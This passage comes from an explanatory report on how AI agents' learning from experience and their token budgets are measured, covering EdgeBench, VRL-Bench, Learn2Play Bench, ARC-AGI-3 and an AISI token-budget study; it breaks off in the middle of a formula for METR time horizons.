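The agent first scored 42.8 points, once it had a program that produced output in the required form. Between the first hour and the fourth, signal processing raised the score from 47.1 to 52.3. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, when the agent calibrated its model of the two merging black holes. This raised the score for the black holes' speed and separation from 64 to 89. That part carries 30% of the total weight, so the overall score rose by more than seven points. Later the agent corrected the waveform from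 one of the two detectors, which raised the score for that part from 47 to 95. This gain was almost twice as large, but the part carries half the weight, so it also added about seven points to the overall score. The run ended at 67.0.

The size of a jump therefore depends on the scoring rules as well as on what the agent learned. The agent's final scores were high on the parts it had tuned by repeated trial, but below 45 on both spectrograms (charts of the signal's frequencies over time).

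Jagged curves like this one become smooth when averaged over many tasks. Suppose that on each of 100 tasks an agent scores 0 until it has the key idea and 100 afterwards, and that the idea comes at a different time on each task. The average score is then the percentage of tasks on which the agent has had the idea, and it can rise gradually over 12 hours even though the score on each task jumps all at once. *EdgeBench* found that the error of its fitted curve fell steadily as it averaged over more tasks, from one to all 134.

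For this reason, the average curve doesn't reliably show when a particular run has finished. Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same moment. On AutoLab, each doubling of the time since the last improvement reduced the odds of another improvement in the next short interval by about 8%, which could be chance. On FrontierSWE, a set of long software tasks, the reduction was 26%. A long stall did not detectably reduce the size of the next improvement on either benchmark.

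### The log-sigmoid curve

*EdgeBench* describes its average curves with the formula

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

Here t is the time worked and S(t) is the average best-so-far score. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how sharply the score rises around t_mid. The curve is called a *log-sigmoid* because it is S-shaped when the time axis is logarithmic, meaning that equal distances represent equal multiples of time.

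With a ceiling of 60 points, a midpoint of 2 hours and a β of 0.8, the score at 2 hours is 60/2 = 30, because t_mid/t is 1. At 12 hours, (2/12)^0.8 is about 0.24, so the score is 60/1.24, or about 48.4. At 72 hours, (2/72)^0.8 is about 0.057, so the score is about 56.8. The score rises by about 18 points in the first ten hours after the midpoint and by about 8 in the next sixty.

The formula means that the ratio of points gained to points still missing from the ceiling is (t/t_mid)^β. In the example, this ratio is 1 at two hours, and every sixfold increase in time multiplies it by 6^0.8, or about 4.2. If β were 1.6 rather than 0.8, the score would be 6 instead of 15 at half an hour, but it would reach 57 at 12 hours. A high β means that most of the progress falls within a narrow range of times.

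No single parameter measures how good the model is. A system with a midpoint of 30 minutes and a ceiling of 20 points gets halfway to its ceiling sooner than the system in the example, but it is much worse. The ceiling is an estimate for the period covered by the data. *EdgeBench* warns against reading it as a permanent limit, because much longer runs may allow approaches that no 12-hour run could use. If the estimated ceiling changes, the midpoint changes too.

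For each of the five models, the log-sigmoid formula accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in the average score over 12 hours. This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because an average of many best-so-far curves is bound to rise fairly smoothly, and a flexible formula with three adjustable numbers can fit most curves of that kind. Three other S-shaped formulas did almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. *EdgeBench* acknowledges that fit alone cannot decide between them, and prefers the log-sigmoid because it can be derived from a theory of how solved parts of a task help with the rest.

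The Weibull curve, one of the alternatives that fit almost as well, includes as a special case the curve for repeated independent attempts at a pass-or-fail task. The shape alone is therefore weak evidence of learning. Learning in people and animals doesn't always follow one formula either. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, exponential curves are the most common, while power laws almost always describe the mastering of complex activities. *EdgeBench*'s evidence that experience helps comes from its comparison with fresh starts rather than from the curve's shape.

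### Does learning speed double every three months?

*EdgeBench* also reports that newer models learn faster, as measured by their two-hour gains on the 18 tasks where first scores were similar, at about 7 points. This gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Those two models alone would imply a doubling every 74 days. A line fitted to the two leading models at each release date gives a doubling time of about three months.

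Newer agents started from a similar first score on these tasks but got much further in two hours than older ones did. More frequent guessing does not seem to explain the difference. The number of submissions did not rise consistently from one generation to the next, but later models turned a larger share of their submissions into new best scores.

It is harder to tell whether the newer models *learn* faster, because models with similar first scores may not have similar knowledge. If most first attempts fail because the program does not yet run properly, an expert and a novice may both score 7, and the expert will then improve quickly by using knowledge it already had. A model that writes better code will also gain more in two hours, even if it makes no better use of feedback. To separate these explanations, the team would have to compare continuous runs with fresh starts for every generation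 of model, but it reports that comparison only for Opus 4.8.

The measure is also tied to a two-hour window. On the full set of tasks, GPT-5.4 was 3.7 points ahead of GLM-5.1 after two hours, but GLM-5.1 gained more over the next ten hours and narrowed the gap to 1.9 points. GPT-5.4's outages may explain part of the change. Even so, a model's progress in the first two hours may be a poor guide to its progress over the rest of a day.

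The trend covers only about seven months and 18 tasks. It cannot continue indefinitely on this scale, because a model that starts at 7 points out of 100 can gain at most 93. Points also differ in difficulty, so an eightfold gain in points does not necessarily mean eight times as much learning.

### Learning across related problems

All the curves so far follow an agent working on one problem. *EvaLearn* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead drew curves over sequences of related problems, with position in the sequence on the horizontal axis. It arranged 648 problems into 182 sequences of seven, such as sliding puzzles with different grids and symbols. Before each new problem, the model saw the earlier problems, its own answers and a judge's comments on those answers. The order within each sequence was random, so later problems were not systematically easier.

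*EvaLearn* has five summary measures, which the table applies to two imaginary models on the same sequence of seven problems. The late starter fails the first three and solves the last four, while the early starter solves the first four and fails the last three.

| Measure | Late starter | Early starter |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 57% | 57% |
| Slope of a straight line through the results, per problem | +21 points | −21 points |
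| Position of the first correct answer (lower is better) | 4 | 1 |
| Longest run of correct answers | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy after a warm-up of three problems | 100% | 25% |

Overall accuracy and the longest run are the same for these two models. The first correct answer comes earlier for the model that got worse, because its position mostly reflects what a model can do at the start. Accuracy after the warm-up is higher for the late starter here, but a model that solved all seven problems without learning anything would also score 100%. Only the slope responds directly to change, but it doesn't reflect the level of accuracy, so a model that is always right has a slope of zero.

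Among real models, the one with the steepest slope was not the most accurate overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the steepest slope of nine models, at 2.08 points per problem, but solved only 35.6% of the problems. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 64.8%, the most of any model. A slope of 2.08 adds about 12 points from the first problem to the seventh, far too little to close the 29-point gap between them. *EvaLearn* suggests that models with a low starting level improve faster because they have easy gains left to make.

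*Continual Learning Bench* measures gain as the score with experience minus the score without it. By this measure, o3-mini also comes out ahead as a learner, gaining 10.5 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 7.2. DeepSeek-R1 lost 9.3 points. Its accuracy without experience was slightly higher than o3-mini's, so a conventional test would not have revealed this difference in learning.

These models are old now, but current ones show a similar split on the games of *Learn2Play Bench*. When agents could keep notes, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0 points, compared with 51.1 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Qwen improved more from its first few games to its last few, by 25.2 points compared with 23.0 for Opus. Each agent played only three series of each game, so the difference in improvement may be chance, but the ten-point difference in average score probably is not. Either way, Opus would be the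 better choice for these games, because Qwen's faster improvement did not make up for its lower start within the games played.

A rising curve over related problems can also come from copying. If the seventh problem closely resembles the third, an agent can reuse the old answer without working out a rule. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) studies an agent that converts database code from Oracle's system to PostgreSQL and remembers its earlier conversions. The paper recommends plotting, beside every learning curve, the score of a simple program that only copies and uses no model. It doesn't accept a gain smaller than the copier's as evidence of learning. When this rule and five others were applied to one of the paper's own experiments, a result that had seemed positive no longer provided any evidence of learning.

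## How can learning be told apart from luck and prior knowledge?

Suppose an agent fails three times to repair the login page and succeeds on the fourth try. It may have learned from the failures, or it may have had a one-in-four chance on every try. It may also have seen the right fix many times in training and only needed to be told that its first choice was wrong. An agent that learned something general should need fewer tries on a similar fault later, while one that got lucky will again need about four. One that relied on its training may do badly on a website unlike any it has seen.

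Learning, luck and prior knowledge can all produce the same rising curve over repeated attempts. To separate them, researchers add a *control*, a second condition in which one of the three cannot affect the score, and compare the two scores.

### Starting over with the same total time

The simplest control for luck is to give the agent the same total time but restart it periodically with no memory of earlier attempts. *EdgeBench* does this by comparing one 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour runs. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points in the continuous runs and 36.1 when taking the best of the six shorter runs.

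Extra draws therefore do not explain the whole score, but the 6.9-point gap comes from one model and one way of dividing the day.

The gap also reflects more than learning, because the continuous agent keeps its work as well as its knowledge. If a task takes half an hour to set up, six restarts use three of their twelve hours on setup, while the continuous run uses only half an hour. The continuous agent would have this extra time to improve its work even if it ignored its feedback. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving a fresh agent either the files or the feedback, but not both.

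Prior knowledge is harder to rule out this way. Opus 4.8 starts with the same knowledge in both conditions, so that knowledge alone cannot cause the gap. But a day of feedback may mostly help it identify which parts of that knowledge apply to the task.

### A shared first attempt and a strict reset

*VRL-Bench*, which Bai and colleagues published in September 2026, controls for luck attempt by attempt. It measures *SR@T*, the share of tasks that an agent solves within T complete attempts, stopping at the first success. This is close to Seq@K when the agent keeps notes on its failures and is ordinary pass@k when it keeps nothing, so the difference between the two scores is what the notes added.

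The comparison depends on a strict reset as well as a shared first attempt. The agent may not return to a saved, half-finished purchase to try a different click. A method that allowed this would show the agent the results of several choices within one "attempt", and the extra feedback would make the agent seem to learn faster. Bai and colleagues left out LATS, a well-known search method, partly for this reason.

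Bai and colleagues tested three models on 640 small web-page exercises from MiniWoB and 100 shopping goals from WebShop. Reflexion, the oldest of the methods, has the agent write a short account of each failure. DC-Cu keeps rewriting a single sheet of advice, and ACE adds entries to a playbook without deleting any. VEX², their own method, has the model list rival plans and divide the remaining attempts among them. The table gives the percentage of cases solved within six attempts.

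| Test and model | No memory | Reflexion | DC-Cu | ACE | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 51 | 46 | 59 | 61 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39 | 55 | 45 | 50 | 56 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50 | 46 | 39 | 45 | 58 |

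Each of the three older methods did worse than plain retrying in at least one row. VEX² did better in all six rows, although the 95% intervals for GLM-4.7-FlashX include zero.

In the first row, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 157 of the 640 exercises on its first attempt, so it started at 75.5%. With VEX² it later solved 118 of the 157 and reached 93.9%, a gain of about 18 points. The same model with no memory solved 76 of the 157 just by trying again, so about 12 of the 18 points needed no learning. Without this control, someone who saw only the VEX² curve might attribute the whole gain to learning.

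Luck can still affect this comparison, because the conditions share only the first attempt. On WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX with VEX² solved 15 goals that it missed without memory, but missed 7 that it solved without memory. The net gain of 8 goals is well within what chance could produce. *VRL-Bench* also matches the number of attempts but not the number of tokens, and writing and rereading notes uses extra tokens. Prior knowledge matters too. All of these models were trained on a lot of text about online shops, so a failed purchase may prompt a model to use knowledge it already had rather than teach it anything new.

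### Games with invented rules

A test can reduce the role of prior knowledge by using rules that do not exist anywhere else. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li and colleagues, October 2026) uses 20 text games written for this purpose. In one, a player earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work does not help. An agent that relies on what it knows about offices should do badly until it pays attention to the results of its actions.

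The control for luck is the condition in which agents kept nothing from one game to the next. When the software instead put the full record of earlier games into the prompt, Claude Opus 5 improved by 11.4 points over the series and averaged 48.2, compared with 36.6 without the record. Kimi K3 improved by 16.9 points with the record and 0.3 without it, and its average was 48.0 compared with 31.9. Since the rules were new and the agents without memory did not improve, this is good evidence that models with fixed weights can learn from experience, at least within a series of games.

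The size of the improvement can still be misleading. In the coding scaffold OpenCode, the small model GPT-5 Mini improved by 9.2 points over its series but averaged only 22.3. The same model averaged 30.5 in a simpler scaffold with no memory. Much of its apparent learning in OpenCode may have been recovery from a poor start.

An agent can also improve at a repeated game by memorizing the answer. Ten of the 20 games therefore change their characters, objects or layout every time but keep the same rule. In one of them, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he refuses. In three of its games, GPT-5 Mini chose the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had both accepted and refused dishes in that position. Opus 5 worked out a condition involving five features of a dish and applied it to new menus.

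Li and colleagues ran these ten games with and without changes between rounds to measure the difference. The table shows the average improvement per round, in points.

| Model in OpenCode | Same version every time | New version every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
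| Qwen 3.8 Max (nine games) | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet 5 looks like the fastest learner of the six models when the game version repeats, but it is the slowest when the version changes. More than half of its improvement seems to have come from knowledge of the particular version it repeated. Opus 5 kept about 86% of its improvement when the version changed. With three series per game, small differences between models mean little, but the drops for Sonnet 5 and the Gemini models are large.

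When a task's rules are invented, a system can't know the answer in advance, but it can still know how to look for it. In a game about predicting the output of an unknown machine, Opus 5 wrote a program to search for the machine's coefficients. In the next round it added Gaussian elimination, a textbook method for solving equations, to check whether its solution was the only one. It scored 100 in both rounds. It had to discover the machine's rule by experiment, but it already knew the mathematics it used.

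An agent can learn even if its score stays flat. In a game about an inn with haunted rooms, Opus 5 learned the rules but planned badly. It correctly listed which guests could not stay in which rooms, then filled the rooms in order of arrival and had no safe room left for the last guest.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) goes further by withholding the goal from the player. The benchmark, launched in March 2026, is a set of 135 small games played on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. On each turn the player sees the grid and makes one move, which may be a key press, a click on a cell or an undo. Winning a level opens the next one. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and the designers tried to require nothing beyond a basic grasp of objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals.

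The designers tested for both prior knowledge and luck. They treated two games as too similar if one program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also had programs press buttons at random for up to a million moves, and required that these programs win no level after the introductory one. The introductory levels are easier, and in one game a random player wins the first level once in 355 tries.

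The scoring penalizes trial and error. If people need h moves to finish a level and the agent needs a moves, the agent's score for that level is

(h/a)².

An agent that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more, with weights from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. An agent that finishes only the first three levels, using twice the human number of moves on each, scores 25% × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%, for the game. To save money, the testers stop a run once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, when success would earn only 4% for that level.

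When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading models scored between 0.1% (Grok 4.20) and 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). By July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 had reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 30.16%. In September GPT-6 came close to 100%, but in only one of the two setups that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares.

In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% this way. The other setup uses an adapter for OpenAI's models that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compacts the record when it gets long. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, depending on the reasoning effort the testers requested. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize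 figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The adapter only lets the model keep more of its own thinking and gives it no hints about the games, so the higher score reflects learning at least as much as the lower one does. The 30-point gap shows how much a model's apparent ability to learn can depend on what the scaffold preserves.

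Scaffolds that people build for particular games can bring in the builders' own understanding. The foundation hired researchers to write scaffolds around three of the public games and then tried them on the other public games. With one scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The scaffold apparently supplied a strategy that happened to fit the first game.

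Luck and brute force cannot account for the recent scores. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Prior knowledge is harder to exclude. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train a model on them. It also reports that Gemini 3, while solving an earlier puzzle in the series, used the series' numbering of colors even though the prompt had not mentioned it, a sign that earlier puzzles had entered training data. To counter this, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and gives them mostly different mechanics from the public ones.

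We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise from 0.5% to 100% in eight months came from practice on similar games. Either way, current models can quickly work out an unfamiliar game of this kind. The role of practice matters more for predicting how they will do in an unfamiliar company or laboratory.

### People under the same rules

People also bring prior knowledge to a new game and can get lucky. Their results help show how much anyone could be expected to learn from a few rounds.

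Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, had eight students play 20 rounds of Twenty Questions with a fixed list of 157 possible words. All eight ended with a higher total score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the comparison. The students often improved noticeably after a single game. The models tested are now outdated, as is the conclusion that models learn more slowly than people.

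*Learn2Play Bench* offers a more current comparison, with 21 to 30 college students playing each game.

| Player | Average peak score | Average score | Improvement over the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Five best students on each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
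| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that the best students reached higher peaks than any agent. This comparison has the same flaw as a best-so-far curve. For each game, they picked the student with the highest peak score from more than 20 players, but they averaged each agent's peaks over three series. Picking the best of 20 or more agent runs would also raise the agents' peaks. Both agents are far ahead of the average student on all three measures.

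The agents could also write and run programs, which helped a lot in the game about the unknown machine, while the students could not use code. The two best students in that game also stopped experimenting. One ran 40 tests in the first round and none by the fifth. They may have been bored, tired or confident, and comparing scores cannot distinguish any of these from slow learning.

The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 also comes from a selected group. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among those who completed it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people in ten solved each one. momom2, a pseudonymous forum writer, objects that drawing a baseline only from successful players is "basically p-hacking", or adjusting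 an analysis until it gives the desired result.

The objection is fair for the launch results, because an average member of the public would have scored well below 100%, so the gap between people and models was smaller than it looked. But the same choice makes the later results more impressive, because GPT-6 Astra beat the typical *successful* player.

Counting moves also leaves out the computation a model does between them. A run of GPT-6 Astra with the adapter at its highest effort setting cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Measured in moves, the model learns from less experience than people do, but each move costs far more.

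### Feedback with the information taken out

Even with all these controls, notes and feedback might help regardless of their content, because extra text could lead the model to think for longer or try something different. To check this, an experimenter could give the agent feedback of the usual length and style but with no useful information in it. For example, an agent working on the login page might get a reviewer's remarks about somebody else's checkout page. If these remarks raised its success rate as much as the real ones did, the improvement with the real remarks would not show that the agent had learned from their content.

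None of the benchmarks above reports this control, but two experiments by Wang and colleagues come close. In the first, models wrote themselves a strategy for Twenty Questions, either from the rules alone or from the rules and the experience of five games. The strategies from the rules alone lowered scores by 9% to 48%, while those informed by experience raised them by 4% to 6%, so having a strategy in the prompt was not enough to raise scores in that game. The pattern did not hold in the second game, which is about finding the player with a different secret word. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 4 of 32 games with no strategy, 5 with a strategy based on experience and 10 with one based only on the rules.

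In the other experiment, Bai and colleagues varied how often an agent saw its own reflections. The agent, which ran on the older model GPT-4o-mini, wrote reflections after failures, and the software withheld them with a fixed probability before each new attempt. On 134 household tasks in a text world called AlfWorld, the agent solved 76.1% within six attempts when it always saw its reflections, 81.3% when it saw them about three-quarters of the time, and 74.6% when it never did. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, it scored 49% when it always saw them and 50% when it never did. Most of these differences could be due to chance. Withholding a reflection is also a weaker test than replacing it with an irrelevant one, because withholding it reduces the amount of text the agent sees as well as the information.

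The AlfWorld records also suggest that the missing control could matter. Agents that did not see their reflections exactly repeated their previous sequence of actions in about 38% of later attempts, compared with about 11% for agents that did. None of the 304 exact repeats succeeded, while changed sequences succeeded about 19% of the time. If that 19% applied equally in both conditions, the drop in repetition alone would raise the success rate of a later attempt from about 12% to about 17%. A note that said only "do something else" might produce the same increase.

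## How much do ordinary budgets understate what models can do?

An agent that uses feedback well still fails if it runs out of tokens before finishing the task. Many published tests allow only small budgets, so some of the recorded failures may have this cause. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published a study of how much scores rise when models get many more tokens than usual.

### The AISI study

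The main experiment tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold and attempted the same tasks from five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE; expert questions from many subjects) and HealthBench (medical conversations, which a grader scores against criteria written by physicians). The experiment used 86 to 100 tasks from each benchmark except FrontierMath, where it had only 12.

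Each model made ten runs at every task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. Each run had a token limit of 5 to 30 million, depending on the benchmark, and the software compacted the context whenever it grew too long. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the software ended the run if three answers in a row had the same meaning.

For cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues reused results that AISI had collected earlier using nearly the same method. Ten models had attempted 71 short exercises with up to 50 million tokens per run. Five had attempted The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated network attack, with up to 100 million. Some models took part in more than one of these tests, so there were 12 models in total.

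A run counts as a success from the moment the model submits a correct answer, even if the model later changes its answer. The capability curve for a benchmark shows the share of runs that had succeeded by each number of tokens, so it cannot fall as tokens increase. When the experimenters counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

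The scores for small budgets come from the early part of these long runs. A model that knew it had few tokens might have worked faster, so this method could somewhat overstate the gains. But the scaffold was deliberately plain, and a better one might have got more out of the extra tokens.

### What the extra tokens added

The table shows the average gain across the six models, with both feedback conditions combined. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, because the budget increases differed greatly in size.

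| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Enlarged budget | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

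The usual budgets therefore understate performance substantially on two of the benchmarks, but both large gains are uncertain. The study reports gains of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 points on HLE. Each of the 12 FrontierMath problems is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain there is about 1.4 extra problems.

Grader leniency cannot explain the HLE gain. Each extra answer gives the grader another chance to pass a wrong one, so McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models regrade more than 2,300 answers. They found that the original grader had accepted one wrong answer and rejected 22 correct ones.

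The gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the budget rose by only 37%. The score was still climbing almost as steeply as on FrontierMath (last column), though a rate measured over such a short range is unreliable. This suggests that TerminalBench has more room for improvement beyond its usual budget than McFadyen and colleagues conclude.

The "usual" budget for TerminalBench is also generous. Its public leaderboard limits time, not tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues converted the longest limit, 3.3 hours, into 7.3 million tokens. The median limit is only 15 minutes. The shortest limits correspond to about 0.9 million tokens, and a model with so few would lose far more than 1.3 points. AISI's July 2026 post on the same research reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The 1.3-point and 25%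 figures are compatible because they compare different budgets, but either alone would mislead readers about how much budgets matter for software tasks.

Published results often leave out the budget. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report scores on these benchmarks, including developers' announcements and leaderboards. They found that 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit and 28 did not say how many answers the model could submit. Without this information, readers can't tell how much the budget held the score down.

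Scores on HealthBench barely rose when models had 600 times the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model answering a medical question has no code to run. That cannot be the whole explanation, because scores on HLE did rise, and the models had no tools there either. Much of the HLE gain came from submitting many short answers, and the gain was larger when the model was told that its earlier answers were wrong.

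### Is the curve still rising?

To test whether a score was still rising when the tokens ran out, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget and calculated

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y(cap) is the score at the largest budget and y(cap/2) is the score at half of it. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.30, converts the gain from a doubling into the gain from a tenfold increase at the same rate. If a score goes from 64 to 65 between 5 and 10 million tokens, g is about 3.3 points. They treat a curve as flat if g is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

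A curve can pass this test with very few late successes. With 100 tasks and five runs at each, one success adds 0.2 percentage points, so two late successes make a curve count as still rising. On FrontierMath, a single late success gives g a value of about 5.5. A flat result isn't conclusive either, because a stalled run can still jump later. McFadyen and colleagues present the threshold as a descriptive convention, and it is more useful as a warning sign than as a measurement.

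By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. On HealthBench, every model leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

The cybersecurity results are the clearest sign that even a very large budget can understate what models can do. All ten models were still improving on the short exercises at 50 million tokens. According to AISI, agents solved about 8% of these exercises only after 10 million tokens or more, and the latest models scored even higher with over 100 million.

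On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still making progress at their largest budget. The other two leveled off, apparently for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, got stuck early, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the 32 steps. A plateau therefore doesn't show by itself whether a model has reached the limit of its ability or has few steps left to complete.

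### Failures at the budget limit

Statisticians call an observation *censored* when it stops before its outcome is known. If a patient is still alive when a medical trial ends, the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. Similarly, a *budget-censored failure* shows that the agent did not solve the task before running out of tokens, but not whether it would have solved it with more.

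A failure is censored if the run ended because it ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, when models were told whether their answers were right, 66% of runs succeeded, 21% stopped because the model was repeating itself and 13% ran out of tokens. Censored runs made up 39% of the failures there, compared with 14% on FrontierMath, 8% on HLE and about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro.

HLE had one of the largest gains, but at 5 million tokens the budget was no longer the main obstacle, because most failed runs ended with the model repeating the same answer. Raising the limit to 50 million would probably do little unless something prompted the model to try a new approach. TerminalBench had a much smaller gain, but for a large share of its remaining failures, it is still unclear whether a larger budget would help.

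The rule against repetition may have cut off some runs that would have recovered. McFadyen and colleagues used a language model to decide whether answers had the same meaning, and they note that the model's judgments may have been stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can beat an older one by solving tasks that the older one never solves, solving the same tasks more often, or solving them with fewer tokens. Reach and reliability, defined earlier, cover the first two. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve a task within its reach.

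McFadyen and colleagues estimated how each of these changed from the oldest model to the newest, for tasks of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Short cyber exercises | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
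| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 points | +10 points | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cyber exercises, both improved most on the harder tasks. The FrontierMath figures need particular caution because they are based on 12 public problems that may have been in the newer models' training data.

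Efficiency is harder to compare between models. A newer model's average token use includes difficult tasks that an older model never solved, and these tend to need more tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues compared only the tasks that every model could solve, the newest model still used about 60% fewer tokens on the cyber exercises and 39% fewer on TerminalBench. FrontierMath had too few shared tasks for the comparison.

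Newer models tended to get their first successes after fewer tokens, which makes a tight budget less limiting. But a tight budget understates a model more if the model can also solve tasks that need far more tokens. Suppose an older model can solve only tasks needing up to 1 million tokens, while a newer one can also solve tasks needing 20 million. A test with a limit of 2.5 million could give both the same score, because it would include everything the older model can solve but none of the additional tasks the newer one can.

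The evidence that newer models gain more from larger budgets is good in cybersecurity and mixed elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens once it had begun to succeed, and compared this with its release date. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the ten models on the cyber exercises. It was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, which could easily be chance with only six models, and close to zero on HealthBench and HLE. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. So a fixed budget can hide more of a newer model's ability, but it doesn't always do so.

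### How token needs grow with the length of a task

Scores on cybersecurity and software tasks keep rising with the budget partly because the tasks vary widely in length. AISI examined 78 of its own cyber exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. For each task, it compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it.

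The number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in proportion to the time it takes a person, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five times as many tokens if the power is 0.7, and ten times as many if it is 1. Wasteful agents are not the main cause of this growth, since the comparison uses the successful run that used the fewest tokens. Each increase in the token budget should therefore let models complete somewhat longer tasks.

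The true relationship may be steeper than this. The comparison leaves out tasks that no agent solved within its budget, and those probably include the ones that need the most tokens. AISI's examples are also steeper, with thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures must be loose, since tokens rise about a thousandfold from a minute to an hour, which is only 60 times as long, but they do convey the scale. On MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

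### Time horizons depend on the budget

The link between human time and difficulty is also the basis of a popular measure of progress. METR introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

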